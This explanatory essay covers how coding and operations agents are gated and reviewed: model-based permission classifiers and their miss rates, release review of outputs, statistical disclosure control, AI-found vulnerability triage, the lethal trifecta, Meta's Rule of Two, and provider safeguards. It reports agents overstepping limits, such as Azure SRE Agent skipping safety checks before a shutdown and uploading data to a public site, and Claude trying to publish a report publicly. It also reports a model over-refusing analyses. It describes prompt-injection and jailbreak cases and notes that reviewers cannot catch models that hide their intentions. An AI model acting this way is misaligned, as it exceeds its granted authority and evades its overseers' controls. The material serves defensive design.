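Independent researchers got much worse results with deliberately vague requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 maintenance tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the exact targets were not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because its classifier doesn't check edits inside the project folder, which made up 36.8% of all changes. When the expected command wasn't available, Claude often got the same effect by editing a file. Among the actions the classifier did check, it still missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

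In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks in November to find out why. They tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the user doesn't mention this limit. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves.

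Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result. Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had each product's reviewer judge the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Miss rate with the original request | Miss rate with limits stated | False block rate with the original request | False block rate with limits stated |
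|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't consistently help. The apparent sharp drop in misses with one newer Claude model came only from its refusals at the second stage, which Claude Code treats as blocks.

Approving these actions may not have been an error, since the reviewers had no way of knowing the rules, but a careful reviewer might have asked whose files the user meant. The test shows a limit that better models won't remove, because no reviewer can enforce a restriction the user has never expressed.

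The reviewers also made mistakes that the wording of the request doesn't explain. When the requests stated the limits, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk but approved 16 of them, usually because it considered the effect small or reversible. Claude Code's reviewer was inconsistent. In three passes over the same 24 excessive actions with the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16.

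Yang and colleagues also tested nine models with a common procedure, and their results are evidence against hiding tool results from the reviewer. When the limits were stated but tool results were hidden, the models missed 60% of the excessive job cancellations, because a command to cancel a job contains only its number. When they could also see earlier results, which listed each job's owner, they missed 4%. Auto mode withholds this information from its classifier to protect it from attackers' text. A company could get some of the accuracy and some of the protection by having trusted software look up the job's owner and give the classifier only that fact.

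Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. When all three repeated the 128 tasks with the rules included, none proposed an action that went too far. Claude Code left the system in the correct state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%, and Codex in 99%, up from 34%. These are best-case results, because the researchers took the rules from the answer key and a real user would forget some. Even so, writing a sentence about the limits before a task starts may well prevent more harm than reviewing dozens of approval requests during it.

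### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and all ten reach the reviewer. For Auto-review, suppose also that only 720 actions leave the sandbox, as in OpenAI's snapshot. The table applies the published rates to this example.

| Reviewer | Source of the rates | Dangerous actions that run | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Anthropic's 1,053 testers | 8.6 | Not measured |
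| Auto mode | The same dangerous commands | 1.1 | Not measured |
| Auto mode | Real sessions at Anthropic | 1.7 | 40 |
| Auto-review | Artificial overeager actions, real requests at OpenAI | 1.0 | 6 |
| Claude Code's reviewer | Yang and colleagues' vague requests, first run | 5.4 | About 3,700 |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable, because they use the same commands. The others come from different test sets, so they can't show, for example, that Auto-review is safer than auto mode. The last row applies rates from unusually vague requests to ordinary work. Nobody would keep using a reviewer that blocked 3,700 harmless actions, but the row shows how much the estimates depend on the test.

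At the rates from real sessions, auto mode blocks about 48 of 10,000 actions, and 40 of those are harmless. A person could review the 48 with some care, while reviewing all 10,000 would take about 22 hours at the pace of Yan's participants, who spent roughly eight seconds on each action. But a person who reviews only blocked actions can't catch the 1.7 dangerous ones that auto mode allowed, and might wrongly release some of the dangerous ones it blocked. Yan's second group approved nearly half of the excessive actions that a model had referred to them.

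### How users loosen the limits

Many users who are supposed to approve each of an agent's actions let some or all of them run without asking. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands without a prompt. In 5% of cases the rule covered any command, and in another 43% it covered programs such as Python, which can run any code the agent writes. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

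OpenAI found the same habits among its own staff. A sizable minority had allowed every command that began with "python". One configuration file always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with no restrictions, which made any limits on the first copy pointless.

These workarounds change what model approval should be compared with. For someone who has switched the checks off, even a reviewer that misses 17% of overeager actions is a large improvement. While auto mode is on, it also ignores broad rules of this kind, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. OpenAI advises users to reduce the number of harmless actions that require review by giving the agent access to the specific folders and commands it regularly needs.

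Model approval compares less favourably with human approval when the user reads every request. Anthropic acknowledged in March that switching such a user to auto mode is arguably a step backwards.

### Keeping people on high-stakes changes

Both companies advise against relying on model approval alone. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. OpenAI calls Auto-review a complement to good sandbox design and monitoring, not a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have stopped. They add that the reviewer isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

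It can still make sense to have people approve the most dangerous actions, even though they caught 13.6% in one study. Unlike a tester who has clicked through 50 prompts, an engineer who approves two production changes a week has time to check, has a stake in the outcome, and often knows the unstated rules, such as which tables the finance team needs at the end of the month. An hour's delay also matters less when the alternative could be a long outage. Neither Anthropic nor Yan tested this kind of review, so the argument for it is not based on a measured catch rate.

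Microsoft has a year's experience with such a system. Its Azure SRE Agent investigates faults in live cloud services and can make repairs. In an account of what went wrong, Microsoft describes four incidents, none of which involved an attacker:

- When its GitHub access expired, the agent worked out the login procedure from the source code of its own harness, asked a researcher to complete the login, and stored the new credentials for later use.
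- It needed to read a screenshot and had no tool for that, so it uploaded the image to a free public website. The image was only a test, but it could have contained customer data.
- It found a customer's password in some code, quoted it in its report, and saved it to memory with a note never to use it.
- It had instructions to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because it remembered a similar case in which that had been safe.

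Human approval would not have reliably prevented several of these incidents. In the first, the agent had asked a person, and the request looked like an ordinary login. In the last, the agent used a route that the approval policy didn't cover. Microsoft therefore responded mainly by moving the controls out of the agent's reach, with a separate virtual machine for the agent's code and a proxy that holds the credentials.

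The agent can read freely, but it can't delete anything, and a person has to approve every other change. Microsoft's *Run modes* treats approval and permission as separate conditions, so approving an action doesn't give the agent access to anything it couldn't already reach. Operators can manage the agent's shared settings, but only administrators can approve its most powerful actions.

Microsoft considers this arrangement safe but too coarse, because it treats restarting a test machine the same as shutting down a critical one. People who must approve every meaningful step are still running the system themselves, but if they approve only the plan, nobody checks what happens afterwards. Microsoft is therefore building a guard outside the agent that scores each action by what it does, what it affects and how current the supporting evidence is. Low-risk actions would run without human approval,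 and a person would review those with a critical target or missing evidence. The company describes this as the least settled part of its design and hasn't published a miss rate for it.

The same approach would suit the slow database. A request to add the index to the live table would go to an engineer, along with the table's size, the likely effect on other queries and the time of the last measurement. With only a few such requests a week, the engineer could read each one properly. The company could check that this happens by occasionally inserting a dangerous request that can't run, as in Anthropic's study.

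## Review before results are shared outside

Suppose the agent has diagnosed the slow database, and the company wants to send the report to an outside contractor who will make the repair. The report includes sample rows from the customer table. An execution gate checks whether an operation may run, and it would probably allow this email because the contractor is an approved recipient. In release review, a reviewer checking whether the content may go to this audience would notice the customers' names and remove the rows. The same report could go unchanged to the company's own database team.

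Release review is a check of a finished result before anyone shares it outside the group allowed to see its inputs. It matters most when the result can't be taken back. For example, if a company sends a contractor a report containing names, it can only ask the contractor to delete them. The agent therefore shouldn't be able to send the report without review. A gate can enforce this by blocking any outgoing file that lacks a reviewer's approval for that exact version.

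### Output checking for health and official data

Health services and statistical offices hold records that researchers need but may not take away. In a secure research environment, researchers analyse the records on the organisation's own system, and trained checkers must approve any result, such as a table or chart, before it leaves. An agent in a sandbox with no outside connection is in much the same position.

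The checkers look for disclosure. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026) defines this as someone learning something new about another person or organisation from released data. In tables of counts, the main concern is small numbers, and counts of one or two are usually risky. The guidance recommends merging categories first, for example by combining two age bands. If the researcher needs the detail, they can blank the risky cells instead, but they must also blank some safe cells so that readers can't work out the missing numbers from the row and column totals.

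Large groups can also be a problem. Safe Researcher Training's *Statistical disclosure control* (2025), which teaches these rules to researchers in the UK, gives the example of a survey in which every student aged 14 or over had tried cannabis. That result discloses something about each of them, however many there were.

Checking can be quick. OpenSAFELY is a British platform for research on electronic health records. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports that it received 447 review requests between July 2021 and October 2022, with a median of five files each. Checkers answered 91% within seven days. Of the 75 reviews they timed, about 55% took less than 10 minutes and about 95% took less than 30. These figures don't measure how many disclosures the checkers missed. In the research service of the Office for National Statistics (ONS), two people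 independently check every output, according to DARE UK's *SOAR*.

### Two harmless tables that reveal one person

Safe Researcher Training uses an invented dataset of 150 people to show how two tables can be safe separately but not together. One table counts everyone by age and socio-economic group. The other counts only people without diabetes. These are the figures for the group labelled ABC1, roughly the middle class:

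| Age | Everyone | People without diabetes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–54 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| 55–59 | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| 60–64 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 65 and over | 11 | 10 | 1 |

No count in either table is below seven, but anyone with both tables can subtract one from the other and find that exactly one person aged 65 or over in this group has diabetes. If a third table gave the average income of people with diabetes by age and group, the average for this cell would be that person's income. A neighbour who knew about the diabetes would then learn the income.

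The training material says there is "no theoretical solution" to this problem, known as differencing, and suggests higher minimum counts. Many organisations require at least ten. Ritchie (2022) attributes the choice of ten partly to its being a round, widely used number, and partly to a now-lost ONS analysis of randomly generated data. That analysis suggested that opportunities for differencing fall very quickly once the minimum rises above five or six.

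A minimum cell count of ten would prevent the second table from being released unchanged, because it contains a 7, an 8 and a 9. But if the researcher blanked only the cells needed to hide those three, the 11 and the 10 in the last row would pass, and their difference would still be one. Merging the ages into two bands, 50–59 and 60 and over, works better even if the first table is already public, because the differences are then six and five.

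The checker can make this correction only if they know about the first table, which another researcher may have released years earlier. Agents could make the problem worse because they can produce hundreds of slightly different tables in the time a researcher takes to produce one.

Such risks are hard for both researchers and language models to judge. *ReLEAF* (Ito, Hsu and Ogata, 2026) tested a system for sharing school data in Japan. Users first explored artificial records, then requested the same analysis of the real ones. Before the trial with researchers, 17 of them did three practice exercises in judging outputs and got 47% right.

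In a later trial, undergraduates prepared their requests with help from a general-purpose language model, and a human expert decided whether to approve them. One student wanted to compare test scores with how regularly pupils had used an e-book system. The table left out the scores of very small groups but still showed that the least active group had one member. The model approved the request, but the expert rejected it because the table revealed that pupil's inactivity. The model could also be too cautious, and in the trial with researchers it repeatedly refused an analysis that the expert then approved. The study had only one expert, so it can't establish an error rate for either reviewer, but its results are a good reason not to let a model make the final decision alone.

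### Checking AI-found flaws before reporting them

When an AI system finds a security flaw in a program, the program's maintainers, who are often volunteers, need to know so that they can fix it. The public, including attackers, normally learns the details later. The review before the maintainers are told is therefore mainly about accuracy, while the review before publication is about the harm the details could cause.

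Through Project Glasswing, which started in April 2026, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the checks on those findings. An outside security firm or Anthropic reproduces the flaw and reassesses its severity. If the flaw is real, the reviewers look for an existing fix and write a detailed report to the maintainers. Anthropic skips this review for some projects whose maintainers have asked to receive findings directly.

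The table combines Anthropic's figures with a May copy of its public dashboard posted by Openwall (2026), and with the number of patches in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026):

| Open-source findings | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
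| Share of reviewed findings that were real | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Most of the reports maintainers received had therefore skipped the review. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a finding as real even if it duplicates another or the maintainers decide not to fix it. The November accuracy figure of 94.2% is thus the share of findings that were real, not the share worth reporting.

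VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, counted 1,654 findings marked as duplicates and 419 withdrawn. It also found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. VulnCheck links those reports to a scanner that leaves validation to maintainers, so they may be better evidence of what happens without prior review than with it.

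VulnCheck also contrasts the 37,966 findings with only 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. That comparison is unfair because maintainers haven't been told about most of those flaws and so can't fix them. Of the 5,087 findings reported by November, about 12% had a known patch, up from 6% in May. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, also finds VulnCheck's criticism partly sound and partly based on a misreading of Anthropic's figures.

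A real bug is not always a vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, received five findings from Mythos Preview. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a confirmed vulnerability. Stenberg's October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), describe AI as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding their security context. An outside firm can confirm that a program crashes, but the maintainers often know best whether an attacker could cause the crash.

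Review can considerably reduce the number of findings shared outside. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, reviewers turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked, private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

Anthropic releases information to the public in stages. Before it tells the maintainers, it publishes only a date and a digest of the finding, which doesn't reveal the content. After the report goes out, it adds the status and severity. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends, and anyone can then check the details against the original digest. This lets Anthropic prove what it found and when, without helping attackers in the meantime.

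### Drafts and pull requests

Office workers and programmers already use simpler kinds of release review. An agent can write an email and leave it as a draft for a person to send. It can also open a pull request, a proposed code change that stays out of the main version until someone merges it. Anthropic reports that a team at Adobe uses agents to build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries, and that engineers then review the finished pull requests. The robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight and reviews their pull requests in the morning.

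Both methods depend on the agent being unable to take the last step itself. By default, Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent push changes to its own working branch but blocks it from pushing directly to the main branch. An email agent needs a similar limit, such as permission to save drafts but not to send them.

On a public project, anyone can read a pull request as soon as the agent opens it. If the change contains confidential information, such as a customer's name, refusing to merge it keeps the information out of the product but doesn't make it private again, so the release review has to happen before the agent opens the request. A draft email that only the sender can see doesn't have this problem, but the sender still has to check the recipients and attachments as well as the text.

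Reviewing a finished result takes fewer decisions than approving every command, but a reviewer with too many pull requests can tire just as someone approving commands does. Anthropic found that Team and Enterprise customers who had adopted auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests. Auto mode may not have caused the whole difference, since keener users may have adopted it sooner, but the extra pull requests still need review.

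### Checking the destination

Software can do part of release review by checking who will be able to see the result. Before an agent uploads code changes or opens a pull request, auto mode's classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Anthropic points out that the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes. For example, a routine upload of a team's private code to its private repository would be a leak if it went to a public one.

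By default, auto mode trusts only the repository in which the agent is working. A company can add its other repositories, storage and internal services to the trusted list. The classifier also has one set of rules for where an agent may share secrets, such as passwords, and another for other confidential information. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

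An incident at Anthropic shows why this check is useful. After Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. Only the audience had changed between the two attempts, so a reviewer who had approved the text for colleagues would have had no reason to object to the text itself. Claude was overeager rather than following an attacker, and it treated a public site as just another place to put a file.

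In a similar case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent prepared to post a script on GitHub's public snippet service to get help with debugging. Auto mode is designed to block this too, because the user may consider the script confidential.

A destination check is an execution gate that covers only part of the decision to release results. It can confirm that a repository is private, but not that everyone with access to it is allowed to see patient records. It also depends on the company's list being correct and on nobody later making a private repository public. Anthropic's 5.7% miss rate on artificial attempts to send data out is another reason to combine the check with a network limit.

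### What the reviewer can't see

A reviewer may not notice everything a reader could work out from a result. The two diabetes tables are a simple case. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a software flaw into a working attack. A note that a new version "fixes a problem with long file names" might once have been safe to publish, but an attacker's agent could now compare the old and new code, find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't updated. Reviewers therefore have to consider what a capable model could infer as well as what a person would.

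Summaries are hard to review because they may not show which source a claim came from. Suppose an agent reads ten documents and writes that a supplier is likely to change owners next year. That claim could come from a newspaper or from a confidential memo about a takeover. The harness can list, next to the summary, every document the agent read and who is allowed to see each one. The reviewer can then treat the summary as confidential unless every source is open to the intended audience or someone has checked each sentence against the sources. This rule is safe but strict, since even a summary that draws nothing from the memo would need the sentence-by-sentence check.

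Labels can also be false. Ito and colleagues describe a request that produces a harmless-looking chart whose labels disguise private values. A checker could catch this by reading the code that made the chart. But in their largest trial, the reviewer assumed nobody was trying to deceive them and didn't examine the code in detail if the output was easy to interpret. That assumption is reasonable for students on a course, but less so for an agent that may have read an attacker's instructions. A company can instead have trusted software generate the labels from the data.

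### More results than reviewers, and the price of waiting

Finding flaws has become much faster than checking them. Anthropic's list of possible flaws grew by nearly 12,000 between early September and early November 2026, while its ledger recorded only 15 more fixes. On its dashboard, Anthropic calls independent human triage and review the "rate limiting step". The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a larger total for all of Project Glasswing, at least 129,000 verified flaws by October.

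Better reports don't necessarily mean less work for maintainers. Stenberg says each report takes hours to days to assess, and better ones take longer. Curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in February 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-generated reports. Worthless reports have since become rare, but good ones arrive in large numbers. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. A release review that checks only whether findings are real can therefore still let through more reports than maintainers can handle.

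But waiting also causes problems. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed flaws rated high or critical that it had not yet reported, and any attacker who found one independently could have used it. By September, Garrity had counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so the effort of reviewing them was largely wasted. Anthropic's usual policy is to publish details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day period for serious flaws from January 2027.

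Valsorda (2026), who formerly led the security team for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that secrecy about software flaws matters much less than it used to, because attackers can now find the same flaws by running their own models. In his view, the ability to tell which findings are real is the scarce resource, and an unknown outsider's report is about as useful as a model's raw output. The argument is convincing for flaws that widely available models can find easily, but weaker for flaws that only a restricted model has found. It doesn't apply to personal data, because an attacker can't recreate a patient's medical history by running a better model.

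### Sampling, tiers and fixed formats

Organisations can reduce the amount of review in several ways, but some suit confidential material better than others.

Sampling means checking a random selection. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports, ten of which contain private details, and a reviewer reads 100 of them. On average, the reviewer finds one of the ten, and if the company sends out the other 900 reports, nine leaks go with them. Holding the whole batch until the reviewer has finished is safer, because there is about a 65% chance that the reviewer finds at least one leak and the company decides to check the rest. There is still about a 35% chance that the reviewer finds none and the company releases all ten. Sampling suits bug reports better, because a false one wastes some of a maintainer's time but doesn't expose anyone.

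Tiered review gives the riskiest results the most attention. Safe Researcher Training divides statistics into "high review" and "low review" types. A table of counts is high review, so a checker has to look at the numbers. Regression coefficients, which describe the relationship between variables across a whole dataset, are generally low review and can usually be released without such a check. Software can apply some of these rules. *SACRO*, a British research project, set out to build a semi-automated system for checking common outputs, and the ONS has since tried a similar tool in its own service.

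Tiers work only if results are sorted accurately. Anthropic contacts maintainers partly according to how serious a flaw is. In September, Garrity compared the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If nearly everything is rated urgent, the rating doesn't help anyone decide what to read first. With confidential material, the danger is rating too low, because a result wrongly placed in the low tier may be released without anyone reading it.

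A fixed output format limits what a result can contain. Ito and colleagues describe MORF, a platform for research on data from online courses. It ran researchers' programs on the real data but returned only standard measures, such as prediction accuracy. This protected students without requiring a long application process, but researchers struggled to plan their analyses and deal with errors because they couldn't see the data.

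The agent's report to the contractor could also follow a fixed format, with fields for the table, query type, query time and recommended index. Trusted software could check each field, and there would be nowhere to put a customer's name. But if the database were slow only for customers with unusually long delivery notes, the format would have no field for that explanation, and someone would have to write and review it separately.

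## Which sensitive material a model can safely discuss under these limits

AI developers often have models refuse to discuss sensitive material, but limits on an agent's actions can sometimes replace the refusal. To check whether they can, a developer can suppose that the limits work perfectly and the agent can only show plain text to the person who asked. If no harm could follow, the danger came from the agent's own actions, and the model can discuss the material freely. If harm could still follow, it would come from what the reader does with the answer, which a sandbox or an execution gate can't prevent. The developer then has to withhold the answer or control who receives it.

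### Suspicious files and emails

An employee gets an invoice from an unknown supplier and asks an agent whether the attachment is safe to open. The attachment may contain a script that attacks the employee's computer, as well as hidden instructions meant for the agent. The agent doesn't need to refuse for either reason, because the company can put the file in a sandbox with no network link, passwords or other documents. There the agent can read the script and explain, for example, that it downloads a program from an outside server. If the hidden instructions tell the agent to forward the employee's emails, it can't read or send them. The quarantined model in the dual-model pattern is safe for the same reason.

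The attacker can still influence the answer. The hidden text might get the model to call the file harmless, and the employee might then open it. The company can act on a warning from the agent, but it shouldn't release a file just because the agent calls it safe.

Malware is also a hard case for the test, because a detailed explanation of how it works could help a reader write more of it. Even a security team with a perfect sandbox may therefore not get an answer from the strongest model. For example, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that when users ask the company's September 2026 model to look for flaws in compiled programs, it passes the request to a weaker model. The sandbox protects the team from the file, but Anthropic's restriction concerns how a reader could use the answer.

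### The lethal trifecta

A model can safely discuss customer records with an employee who is allowed to see them. The danger is that the agent sends them to somebody else. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three abilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside

An email assistant can have all three. An attacker sends it a message asking it to forward the user's password reset emails and then delete them. The assistant reads the message, finds the emails and sends them.

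Willison listed more than a dozen products in which this kind of attack had worked, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel that carried the data out. The products could still read confidential data after these fixes, which is good evidence that restricting a model's actions can replace refusing to handle such data.

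A vendor can't do the same for users who combine tools from different sources. One tool might read private files, another might fetch web pages, and a third might send messages, with nobody responsible for the combination. A single tool can also provide all three abilities. GitHub's official tool server let an agent read public issues, which anyone can write, read private code, and open pull requests that could expose that code. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a later case in which PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny print on a web page that posed as a programming guide. Google's coding tool Antigravity read the page, collected passwords and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out through its browser.

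Willison distrusts products that promise to detect such attacks. They often advertise that they catch 95% of them, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. He advises users to avoid the combination altogether.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in any one session:

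- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes as well as messages, so the rule also covers an attacker who wants to delete the customer table rather than steal it. An agent that needs all three properties must not work on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable check.

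The table uses Meta's examples and adds what each restriction costs.

| Combination | Example | What the developer restricts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's personal details | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the assistant doesn't open web addresses it has constructed itself | Frequent interruptions, and some pages it can't open |
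| A and C | A research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms | The browser runs in a sandbox without saved logins, and the assistant gets little private information beyond the request | No use of the user's accounts or files |
| B and C | A coding agent that changes live company systems | A filter admits content only from trusted authors | No public bug reports or outside web pages, and some harmless material lost to the filter |
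| A, B and C | An email assistant that reads everything and can write to anyone | A person checks its actions | Delay, and reliance on the reviewer's attention |

In practice, the choice is often narrower than the table shows. The slow database has a delivery-notes field that customers fill in, so an agent that reads the customer table gets private data and untrusted content at once. Unless the company removes that field, it has to restrict what the agent can change or send. Medical referrals and job applications also combine private data with untrusted content, so an agent that reads them needs the same restrictions. Meta suggests that an email assistant could instead read messages only from trusted senders, such as close friends. But a friend may forward an attacker's text without noticing, and a company can't ignore everyone it doesn't know.

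An agent can sometimes switch from one permitted combination of properties to another partway through a task. In Meta's example, an agent first researches something on the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. The attacker's text may still be in the prompt, but the agent can no longer send anything out. The developer also has to stop the agent from changing those systems, or it would have all three properties: exposure to untrusted text, access to private data, and the ability to make changes or communicate externally. Starting a new session with an empty prompt has a similar effect, provided the agent doesn't carry over notes that contain the attacker's instructions.

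The rule covers only the most serious effects of prompt injection. Meta warns that it doesn't deal with agent mistakes, excessive privileges or false information in an answer. PocketOS's agent apparently deleted the company's database without an attacker's help, and an agent with only B and C could do the same while meeting the rule. An agent with only A and C can also harm outsiders. In UK AISI's July test, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public project without needing anyone's private data.

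### What the model's provider receives

Even in a sandbox, an agent whose model runs on the provider's servers has to send the provider everything it reads. In the set-up instructions for one of its sandboxes, Anthropic tells users to allow connections to its servers. It recommends this even for companies that get the model through another provider, because a safety check on web addresses still contacts Anthropic by default.

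The model's provider can also read the material, so a company has to decide whether to allow that and for how long. Anthropic set stricter terms than usual for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model that it released in June 2026, by requiring business customers to let it keep all their traffic for 30 days. Anthropic said it would use the data only for safety purposes, log every time an employee looked at it, and delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. It wanted the records because some attacks are visible only across many requests.

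A provider that keeps prompts can detect people who misuse hazardous knowledge, but it also holds confidential material that a hospital or bank may not be allowed to share. In September Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls and, by default, the customer's own staff do any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic keeping their data.

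These terms limit what the provider keeps, but its servers still have to process the text. A company that can't accept that has to run a possibly less capable model on its own computers, at least for the parts of the task that involve confidential documents.

### Why hazardous knowledge needs a different control

Some of the most dangerous things a model can do involve no outside action. Anthropic found that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to break into a system. The model could write one in a sandbox with no network connection, and the user could then copy it out and use it to attack somebody.

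Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapy. Without special training for this, they did better than specialised protein models. The same skill, which involves only analysis, could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Limits on action remove part of the danger. A hacking agent without a network connection can't search for targets or move from one computer to the next, so the user has to do that work. But a skilled attacker may need only the exploit, so the provider also has to control which answers it gives and to whom.

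### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic first limited who could use Claude Mythos Preview by offering it only through Project Glasswing. The project began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, and Anthropic announced in June that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

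On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, but restricted what it answers. Classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier detects such a request, a weaker model (at first Claude Opus 4.8) answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. Mythos 5 is the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic offered it to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

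Before the release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets around the safeguards, and found none. UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) attributes the controls to a jailbreak.

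Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. It is hard for a provider to limit who may read an answer if it doesn't know who its users are.

Anthropic's new classifier blocks that jailbreak in over 99% of cases. This is a strong result for a single attempt, but if 1% of attempts succeed, 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic doesn't expect to eliminate jailbreaks, but it aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can catch people before they use them widely. This is another reason it wants to keep records.

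### OpenAI's trusted-access terms

OpenAI also varies its safeguards according to the user. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes three levels, which in June 2026 applied to GPT-5.5:

| Level | Intended work |
|---|---|
| Standard model | General use, with the normal safeguards |
| Standard model with trusted access | Most defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware |
| Specialised cybersecurity model | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences, with stronger checks on the user |

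OpenAI reviews every application, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Approved users still get some refusals. They may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't build the model into a product for their own customers.

OpenAI's legal terms for organisations, published with its application form, also require the applicant to go through an identity check that includes a government-issued document. The organisation is responsible for everything anyone does with its approved accounts and must report suspected misuse immediately. It must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over a use that broke the terms, and the usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. OpenAI can suspend access at any time without a refund. Government users have a separate tier, which excludes offensive operations.

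In November, OpenAI released a newer specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, at first to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. That training matters because vetting a user doesn't restrict the agent, so a vetted security team still needs a sandbox. Mythos 5 had no cybersecurity safeguards in the tests where it attacked real systems, and approved customers also use it without them. In August, Anthropic was developing safety practices for those customers.

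### What broad refusals cost

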